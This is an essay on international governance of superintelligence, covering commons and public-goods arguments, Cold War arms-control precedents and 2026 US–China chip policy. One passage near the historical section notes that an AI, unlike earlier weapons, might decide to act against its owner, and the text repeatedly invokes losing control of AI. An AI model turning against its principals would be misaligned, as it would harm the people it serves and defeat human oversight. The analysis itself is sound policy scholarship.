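The resources companies use to make AI are the most literal candidates for a commons. Garrido-Merchán lists data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy. Copying a dataset doesn't use it up, but cleaning, documenting and hosting it takes scarce labour and equipment. People already share some of these resources. Members of data cooperatives control the data they pool, and the BigScience project trained an openly licensed language model on a public supercomputer. Garrido-Merchán acknowledges that such projects suffer from free riders and a shortage of computing power, and that some companies call their models open when they are not.

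These arrangements could spread the benefits of AI more fairly, but they have little to do with the race. The strongest models and most of the advanced chips belong to companies, which can refuse access to anyone. Pooling these models and chips would not make them safer. If pooling allowed more groups to build superintelligence, it would add competitors to the race. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it.

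Humanity's freedom from catastrophe fits the idea of a global commons better than AI itself does, because nobody owns it and no country can keep it for itself. It is technically a public good, since one person's safety leaves no less for others, but developers can still use it up. The atmosphere is similar. A stable climate is a public good, but every emitter uses some of the atmosphere's limited capacity to absorb emissions. If ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the world's risk is 9.6%, even though each can truthfully say that its own systems are 99% safe.

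Like Hardin's herders, a country that races to build more powerful AI keeps the gains while everyone shares the risk. Tan calls the danger a "shared catastrophic externality" (an externality is a harm that falls on outsiders). If a government accepts a 5% chance of catastrophe to win the race, about eight billion people face the same risk, and most of them will gain little unless the winner chooses to share the benefits.

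The comparison with a pasture is imperfect because each herder bears a smaller share of a given loss as more herders join, whereas each country would lose just as much from extinction however many countries there were. Even a selfish government must therefore consider all of its own loss, though a small enough risk may not deter it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which applies this kind of reasoning to AGI, gives only informal arguments that the conditions for a tragedy hold and acknowledges that other researchers find a trust dilemma.

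Ostrom's answer is hard to apply to this danger. Her first condition is partly met, because few countries have enough chips to build the most powerful systems. But monitoring is difficult, and most of the people affected have no say in the rules. Penalties in proportion to the offence work only if everyone survives the first offence. Ostrom's communities could watch the grass thin and adjust their rules over generations, whereas an AI catastrophe might come with little warning and leave no chance to correct the rules.

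In *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (*The Lancet Planetary Health*, March 2026), Creutzig, Denton and colleagues take a much broader view, arguing that governments should treat AI itself as a global commons. They divide its dangers into social, planetary and safety risks, which they argue reinforce one another and share causes, including the pursuit of monopoly power over AI. They want to regulate data, energy and computing power, limit AI that acts on its own, and change social media algorithms to make them less polarising.

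This proposal covers quite different problems. A country can regulate its own social media without waiting for its rivals, but it cannot protect itself from a superintelligence that someone else builds. The overlap could still be useful, because regulators who measured the electricity and chips in every large data centre for environmental reasons would also learn where a company could train a dangerous model.

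### Whose effort counts

In the 2025 report *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, several Chinese institutions and elsewhere apply the idea to safety instead of AI as a whole. They argue that the market will supply too little safety because a company pays the full cost of its precautions while everyone benefits. Governments have a similar incentive to leave the expense to others.

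Some public goods are harder to supply than others. In his book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett classified them by whose effort counts. The research group AI Impacts (2016) applied his scheme to superintelligence, and Blomquist and colleagues use three similar categories. The table combines the two.

| Type | Barrett's example | Counterpart in AI | What policy has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
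| Single best effort | Defence against asteroids | Discovering how to control very capable AI | Fund the best research and share the results |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | Basic safeguards wherever people build or use AI | Bring the least careful up to a minimum standard |
| Aggregate effort | Limiting climate change | Developing common safety tests | Divide the work and the cost |
| Mutual restraint | Not using nuclear weapons | Not racing to superintelligence or using it to dominate others | Agree on limits and enforce them |

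Best-effort goods are the easiest to supply, because a single country can pay for them and may gain enough to make that worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues think that if one state learned how to align AI with human intentions and shared the method, others would probably adopt it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a meeting of scientists from different regions, argues that even competitors should share some safety research, as Boeing and Airbus do.

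Other developers would still have to use the method, and they might not if it was expensive or slowed them down. Safety would then depend mostly on the least careful developer. Suppose two careful developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 20% chance, for a total risk of 21.6%. If both careful developers halve their risk, the total falls only to 20.8%, but if the careless one halves its risk, the total falls to 11.8%. A country with careful laboratories might protect itself best by paying for safety in a rival's laboratories.

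A state may not want to share its safety research, because some of that research also makes AI more capable. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think developers can share shutdown mechanisms, testing procedures and plans for responding to accidents without revealing much about how to build more capable AI. Research on alignment, or on supervising systems as they grow more capable, is harder to separate from capabilities research, and it includes most of what people would need to control a superintelligence.

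Restraint costs little money, but each country may still be tempted to abandon it. AI Impacts suggested a taboo like the one against nuclear weapons, which no country has used in war since 1945, even when that might have brought a military advantage. But that taboo applies to using the weapons, which everyone would notice, and it allows countries to keep thousands of them. Merely building superintelligence may be dangerous, and a government might do it in secret.

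The state of the science therefore determines what kind of public good safety is. As long as nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, safety from it depends mainly on mutual restraint. If somebody discovers a reliable method, the problem becomes getting every developer to use it, which will be easier the less it burdens them.

### Who follows a voluntary rule

Most rules for AI have been voluntary. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) starts from a survey that found 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, and evidence that such documents have little effect on what people do. It then models when people would follow such principles.

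The model has a population of 100, interpreted as AI researchers, divided into groups of between 1 and 20. Each person starts with 1 unit of wealth and can either follow a norm, at a cost of *c*, or ignore it. If enough members of a group follow the norm, the whole group is safe. Otherwise, with probability *r*, everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of their wealth, including those who followed the norm. From time to time, one person compares payoffs with another chosen at random and is more likely to copy them if they are doing better. People also occasionally change their behaviour at random.

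Following the norm makes a difference only if the group would otherwise be exactly one person short. It therefore pays, on average, when

*r* × *m* × *P* > *c*,

where *P* is the chance that the group is one person short. In the table, *r* × *m* is 0.5, half of each group has to follow the norm, and every other member has a 50% chance of doing so.

| Group size | Chance of making the difference | Highest cost worth paying |
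|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.09 |

This is why LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation is more likely when groups are small, cooperating requires little sacrifice and people think the risk is high. It also tends to be more likely when a smaller share of the group has to cooperate for the effort to succeed. Only the product of *r* and *m* matters, so a 1% chance of losing everything has the same effect as a certain loss of 1%. They recommend voluntary agreements with modest demands, because each extra demand gives people another reason to refuse. On that view, the broad package Creutzig and colleagues propose would be better split into several agreements.

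The same formula can describe countries. If two countries are racing and both must hold back to be safe, *P* is the chance that the other one holds back. With *r* × *m* at 0.5 and a cost of 0.1, holding back is worthwhile if that chance is above 20%, so this is a trust dilemma. If ten countries all had to hold back, each of the other nine would need to be about 84% likely to do so, assuming they decided independently. This is a reason to start with the few countries that could build superintelligence soon, and to keep others from joining them.

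LaCroix and Mohseni's suggestion to leave research ethics to many small groups does not extend to safety from superintelligence. In their model, each group runs its own risk, so a careful group escapes a disaster that strikes a careless one, and others learn from its example. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill the careful group, leaving nobody to learn from it. For this danger, the group is everyone who can build such a system, and its size depends on who has the chips and the knowledge. LaCroix and Mohseni offer their results only as tentative hypotheses about ethical guidelines, so the problem lies more in extending the model to superintelligence than in the model itself.

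They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it, since people respond to the risk they perceive. This would be bad advice for rival states, because a government that caught its rival exaggerating would have reason to treat the next warning as a trick.

### Whether the label helps

Even the commons that lawyers recognise are in dispute. In December 2017, Scott Pace, the head of staff of the White House's National Space Council, said that outer space was not a global commons, the common heritage of mankind, or a public good. According to *Pace Outlines Trump Administration’s Approach to Space Development and Law*, the space lawyer Joanne Gabrynowicz objected that the Outer Space Treaty's phrase "province of all mankind" is based on the idea that space belongs to everybody. Pace answered that the State Department's lawyers disagreed. President Trump made the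 denial official policy in April 2020 in an executive order, *Encouraging International Support for the Recovery and Use of Space Resources* (Federal Register, 2020).

Scott sees the same attitude in American policy on AI, though his essay presents Pace's words as recent. If the United States will not accept the label for the Moon, it is unlikely to accept it for models built by its own companies. But in the same speech Pace praised the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and national claims to territory. The executive order was meant to reassure companies that want to mine in space. Goehring points out that American officials had often called space a commons in the enabling sense, and that the Secretary of Defense had done so about ten weeks before the order.

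The United States therefore rejected the label but kept the rules. An agreement on superintelligence could also set limits without calling AI a commons, and might be more likely to succeed that way. The term "common heritage" suggests that companies would have to share their profits, which would turn them against an agreement meant mainly to prevent a catastrophe.

Poorer countries have the opposite worry, that talk of a common good will protect the countries already ahead. Blomquist and colleagues describe similar complaints about climate policy, that powerful countries impose uniform duties for a problem they did most to cause. A limit on AI at today's level could leave the United States and China with the best systems and stop anyone else from catching up. Climate negotiators responded to the complaints with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all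 countries have duties but richer ones have more. A ban only on superintelligence would restrict the leading countries most, since few others could build it soon, but it would not by itself give other countries access to existing AI.

The label can also make safety seem like everyone's responsibility. Blomquist and colleagues warn that this could obscure the responsibility of the handful of companies and governments that create most of the danger. A treaty could avoid this by stating who has to do what, as the Outer Space Treaty does when it makes each state responsible for its own companies.

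The hardest objection is that nobody could enforce the rules. *The Tragedy of Productivity* discusses the work of the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who argued in 2023 that those with the most interest in regulating AI have the least leverage. The seabed authority has some leverage because a mining company needs a legal right to the minerals it sells, and other countries can refuse to recognise that right. A state with a superintelligence would not need anyone to recognise its right to use it, so outsiders would have to act earlier, while the state still needed chips, customers or allies.

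International rules can also grow out of national ones. Blomquist and colleagues note that this happened with nuclear safety. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station led to stricter rules in the United States, which later influenced international standards. That route depends on having accidents small enough to learn from. Rockström and colleagues point to a more hopeful case, the ozone layer, which states have protected by agreement, with no higher authority to compel them.

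## What earlier races and treaties between rivals show

In the 1940s, governments failed to agree on how to control the atomic bomb, and the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. In 1987, governments agreed to protect the ozone layer. The attempts at restraint over those four decades are probably the best historical evidence about when rivals will hold back from a dangerous technology.

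### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials seriously considered giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the idea to 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating before an arms race began. The same year, two senior American science officials warned that other countries could catch up within four years.

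The most detailed proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, came from a group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they wanted a United Nations body to own all the world's fissionable raw materials and carry out every dangerous nuclear activity. It would also do research. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. Its plants would be spread across several countries so that no country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed.

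Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it stricter. He wanted violators punished swiftly, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The first step would be a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only in later stages. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then discuss how to check compliance. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

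Whether inspection or disarmament came first, one side would be exposed. Under Baruch's plan the Soviet Union would reveal its secrets first, and the United States could then abandon the agreement and keep its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Under Gromyko's plan the United States would disarm before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb of its own.

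The Baruch Plan might have failed even if its steps had come in a better order. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Stalin did approve a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet position looked weak without one. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* cautions that this does not mean he wanted an agreement. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his.

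The plan had failed by early 1947. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, which surprised most American military planners. The two countries had fewer than 20 bombs between them in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union saw the 1946 Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead. If the United States proposed to freeze AI at today's level, China would have a similar reason to refuse. A ban on superintelligence would avoid part of this problem because no country has superintelligence to give up. In that respect, today is closer to 1944, when Bohr wanted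 to start talks before any country had the bomb, than to 1946, when the United States already had it.

The scientists also planned to supply power stations with nuclear material "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it, but no such material was possible. An agreement on AI written now could easily contain a similar technical mistake, so it would need a procedure for revision.

### The missile gap

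In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that their country was falling dangerously behind, in what politicians called the "missile gap". The estimates in the table come from the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

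| Date of American estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 already in place |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the true number at four, so the February 1960 estimate was 35 to 50 times too high.

American analysts could monitor Soviet missile tests but could see very little of the territory where missiles might be deployed. They reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none. They estimated how many missiles would suit Soviet strategy and assumed that the Soviet Union was building roughly that many. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome model while they developed a better one.

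The US Air Force and politicians in both countries had reasons to prefer a high estimate of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force, which stood to gain from a larger missile budget, forecast that the Soviet Union would have 880 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1964, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, although the head of the CIA had briefed him on Soviet missiles that July. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories "were turning out missiles like sausages". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, he explained to his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

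Better information settled the argument. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* reports that the first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, also told Western intelligence that Khrushchev was bluffing. By autumn 1961 it was clear that the gap favoured the United States and probably had since 1959.

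But the American build-up continued. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and room for another 656 missiles on submarines. According to Weapons and Warfare, Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, said that year that the Soviet Union had had few ICBMs in 1961 but could have built many more, and that the United States had to protect itself because it did not know what the Soviets intended. The Soviets did then build many more, and had 1,527 ICBM launchers in October 1972, according to an American intelligence paper published by The Black Vault. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that American analysts tended to underestimate this later build-up because they did not realise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice for it.

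Some claims that China is racing to superintelligence rest on the same reasoning as claims of a missile gap did. They start from what a rational rival would want and treat missing evidence as a sign of secrecy. But the evidence that China is not racing could also go out of date, as the low count of Soviet missiles did within a few years. Accurate information about a rival's AI would remove one cause of a race, but a government might still fear what the rival could build next.

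### How enemies came to limit nuclear weapons

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, frightened both governments. Within a year they had set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, which were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviets would allow no more than three. The treaty therefore covered only tests that each country could detect from outside the other's territory, and both went on testing underground.

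The Cuban missile crisis did not stop either country from building weapons. It may even have encouraged the Soviet build-up, since Khrushchev had backed down at a time when the United States had many more missiles. Limits on the number of weapons took another ten years.

Missile defence was part of the difficulty, because if one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. McNamara explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Yet five years later the two countries signed a treaty that allowed each of them only two missile-defence sites.

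The United States and the Soviet Union could accept limits on nuclear weapons partly because extra weapons had become nearly useless. McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967) estimated that 400 warheads would be enough to destroy a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The United States had more than 2,200 on alert. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

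A second agreement of 1972, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Each country counted the other's launchers by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. Silos suited satellite counting because they are large, fixed in place and slow to build.

Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the 1972 agreement did not limit the number. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara had already recommended keeping the Minuteman force at 1,000 missiles while giving 400 of them multiple warheads. With three warheads on each of those 400 and one on each of the others, the force would carry 1,800 warheads. After 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union both put more warheads on their missiles, and the world's nuclear stockpile reached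 about 70,000 warheads in 1986.

*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, argues that these agreements still prepared the way for real reductions. This is plausible, since in 1987 the superpowers agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and to let each other inspect their missile bases. But that was 41 years after the Baruch Plan, and the world had been exposed to the danger for nearly all of that time.

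### Germ weapons and the ozone layer

The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons, opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. The United States had already abandoned its germ weapons in 1969, so the treaty required it to give up little more. The treaty did not provide for routine inspections. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

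The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, many of them belonging to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug company. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that 25,000 to 32,000 people worked in the main network at its peak, with about 10,000 more in Defence Ministry laboratories. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the treaty gave Western governments no right to inspect the site. The first senior defector from the programme, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached the West in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty came into force.

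The Soviets could not check American compliance either. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a Soviet belief that the United States had never really ended its own programme, which an American disinformation campaign may have reinforced. Milton Leitenberg, who co-wrote that history, later interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the campaign had not affected the decision to break the treaty, according to his testimony in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Inspections would at least have made it harder for Soviet officials to use that suspicion as an excuse.

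The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Chemists warned of this in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The protocol first required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later amendments required all countries to stop using them, and production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 99%.

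Chemical companies could make substitutes for CFCs, so people did not have to give up refrigerators. Members of the Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined. As more countries joined, those outside stood to lose more trade and had a stronger incentive to join. Poorer countries got extra time and a fund to help with the cost. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

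The United States would have gained from giving up CFCs even if it had acted alone, so it, at least, did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Its officials estimated that the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer, would far exceed the cost whatever other countries did.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol was also hard to hide. In 2018 scientists reported from air measurements that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. The same measurements would have exposed a secret producer anywhere, whereas a germ weapons laboratory could look like a vaccine factory. Nearly every state has joined both the protocol and the Biological Weapons Convention, so membership alone does not explain why the protocol worked so much better.

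### Testing AI against the same conditions

In these cases, restraint worked best when both sides saw the danger, each could check the limit and stopping did not cost too much.

| Attempt at restraint | Did both sides see the danger? | Could they check the limit? | Was the cost tolerable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, but each feared the other more | Not without inspectors | No | No agreement |
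| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Yes, above ground | Yes | Testing moved underground |
| SALT, 1972 | Yes | Launchers only | Yes | More warheads per missile |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Partly | No | Not for Soviet leaders | Massive cheating |
| Ozone, 1987 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near-total phase-out |

The danger from AI is harder to see than the danger from nuclear weapons was after Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accident risks as subtle and dependent on theory. But governments limited CFCs because of a convincing mechanism and a measurable hole in the ozone layer, without waiting for millions of cases of skin cancer. Research on AI risk is roughly where ozone research was between 1974 and 1985, with a plausible mechanism and some small-scale evidence, including the break-ins of 2026, but no measurement that would settle the argument. Governments may also want stronger evidence before giving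 up a source of military power than they needed before giving up CFCs.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, but easier than limits on biological weapons. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a missile silo, but like a vaccine factory, it can use the same equipment for peaceful and dangerous purposes. When SALT capped the number of missile launchers, the superpowers put more warheads on each missile. This suggests that if states limited only the number of chips, developers would put more effort into better algorithms. A chip limit could still give states more time, but they would need to tighten it as algorithms improved.

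Among the conditions for an agreement, AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how much a state would lose by stopping. The superpowers could accept limits because a few hundred warheads were already enough for deterrence, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more powerful AI stops bringing a strategic advantage. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive may see a ban much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. But existing AI could partly substitute for more powerful systems, as other chemicals did for CFCs, and the more seriously a government took the danger of losing control, the less it would expect to lose by stopping.

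### Why the past may mislead

Five attempts at restraint are too few to establish a rule, particularly when the conditions were identified in hindsight. Someone who chose different cases might emphasise leadership, trade penalties or luck. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the Baruch Plan as a single observation whose outcome one large shock could have changed. They recommend studying how the participants made decisions rather than relying on the outcome.

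These cases also come from a world that avoided nuclear catastrophe, so they are weak evidence that another race would end well. If the Cold War had carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of getting through 40 years without one would have been about 67%. With a 3% annual risk, it would have been about 30%. In either case, the survivors could have written much the same history of hotlines, satellites and treaties, so we can't tell from that history whether deterrence was safe or the world was lucky.

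No earlier weapon could decide to act against its owner, as an AI might, so states may have a selfish reason for restraint with AI that they lacked with missiles. Germ weapons are the closest precedent, since they can infect the people who make them. The Soviet germ weapons programme continued for more than a decade even after the accident at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens.

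## What the United States, China and other states have done

President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, at their third summit of the year, and Xi said their countries should make sure AI always stays under human control. On the same day, an American rule took effect that makes it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced AI chips. Both governments have spent 2026 competing over AI while talking about its dangers, so the things they have paid for, restricted, sold and signed are better evidence of where the race is going than their speeches.

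### American policy since 2024

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret during the Second World War. Private companies still build America's most advanced models. The government's nearest equivalent to the proposed programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, not to build AGI.

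The administration's main strategy is *Winning the Race*, the July 2025 plan that declared a race for "global dominance". It aims to remove regulations, build data centres and power supplies, and sell American AI to allies. It also recommends research into how AI systems work and how to control them, but it would not require companies to stop developing AI if that research failed.

Trump has put winning the AI race ahead of safeguards. He has said that beating China is the main thing that matters, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that during Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he again opposed global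 rules that could constrain AI, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Members of Congress also talk of a race. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said there would be "a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing was not an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said the country needed to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". She also said she had not met any American who wanted China's military to use American AI against the United States.

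Warren's party won control of Congress in November, so the next Congress might both restrain American companies and tighten controls on China. From an American point of view these policies fit together, because if the United States slows down, it will keep its lead for longer if China is short of chips. Chinese officials could easily see the combination as a plan to hold China back.

### Who may buy the chips

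Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips that companies use to train large AI models. The United States has limited China's access to these chips since October 2022, but not consistently. The table draws mainly on the history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the newest rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Date | American decision | Direction |
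|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips for China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Government announces it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | Looser |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | Tighter |

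The November 2026 rule extends export controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Earlier controls mostly covered shipments, so a Chinese company could rent restricted chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

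The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles in each operation. An H200 chip scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H200s. The largest training runs use more than 100,000 chips. The rule counts networked data centres as one, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a customer's work between connected sites. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, but would struggle to combine them to train a single large model.

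The same rule formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. The government therefore restricted access to the chips while dropping a control on the export of models that companies train with them.

The H200 sales are hard to reconcile with the idea of a winner-takes-all race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, is the most advanced one China may buy (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A government that expected superintelligence to arrive soon and decide the race would have good reason to block all sales of advanced chips to China. Allowing sales of second-tier chips makes more sense if the aim is to earn money or keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

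Warren attributes the H200 sales to greed. At the hearing, Huang confirmed that Nvidia had given $25 million to Trump's ballroom project. The donation came a couple of months before the administration allowed the sales. The White House says outside institutions manage the Nvidia shares in Trump's investment accounts and denies any conflict of interest, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

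### Chips in unopened boxes

Huang also told the senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that the computers were going to China. Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and blamed a complicated supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which sell machines containing them to data centres and cloud companies.

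Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Huang said Nvidia became suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a list of customers Nvidia would not supply. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The smuggling makes it harder to rely on chips to check compliance with an AI agreement, since Nvidia could not count its own chips at a customer's premises. Treaty inspectors might do better, because governments could give them a legal right to open the boxes and could record each chip when it left the factory.

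Until governments have such powers, smuggling also makes China's computing power harder to estimate. American analysts who know that official sales figures are too low, but not by how much, may assume the worst, as their predecessors did about Soviet missiles.

### What China appears to want

China's published plans concentrate on using AI widely. The AI+ strategy of August 2025 set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

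China has ordered few H200s even though it could buy them under licence. Bessent attributes this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is "probably many years behind". A government trying to reach superintelligence within a year or two would probably buy every good chip it could get, while one that expected a long competition might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on American suppliers. Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as a success, but he probably did not invent the shortage of orders.

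Chinese companies seem less willing to wait. Scott cited reports that they were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to develop their models faster, and the smuggling suggests strong demand inside China too. The heads of several of these companies say they want to build AGI, and the government has not stopped them, though it appears to care most about adoption and self-sufficiency.

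Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights of many of their best models, so anybody can download and run them. This would be an odd choice if China hoped to dominate other countries through a secret breakthrough. Publishing makes sense while China is behind, because free models attract users abroad and reduce what American companies can charge. China might keep more secrets if it took the lead.

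China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times. This too looks more like competing for users than racing to build superintelligence.

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Chinese companies have probably made up for weaker chips by using efficient methods, renting computing power and learning from American models.

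A seven-month gap is far shorter than the two years Aschenbrenner wanted. But at the pace METR found in November, it would still leave China with about a quarter of the leader's time horizon. The comparison covers only released models, so the real gap may be longer or shorter.

On this evidence, China is probably not running a national programme to reach superintelligence first. It is trying to use AI throughout its economy and free itself from American chips, while its leading companies stay close enough to the frontier that the government could change course. The United States has no such programme either, but its companies are further ahead and its politicians speak more openly of winning. China therefore currently has more evidence that the United States is racing than the other way round.

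### Suspicion of American motives

Many Chinese commentators distrust American interest in the dangers of AI. Asia Times reports that before the September summit, state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead. They predicted that the United States would tighten its controls anyway, and that this would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Anyone who thinks this way would see an American proposal to slow down AI as another form of containment.

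State media have reasons to flatter their own side, and American models were still ahead at the time. But the commentators were right about the controls. The United States tightened them less than two months after the summit, and Chinese buyers ordered few H200s.

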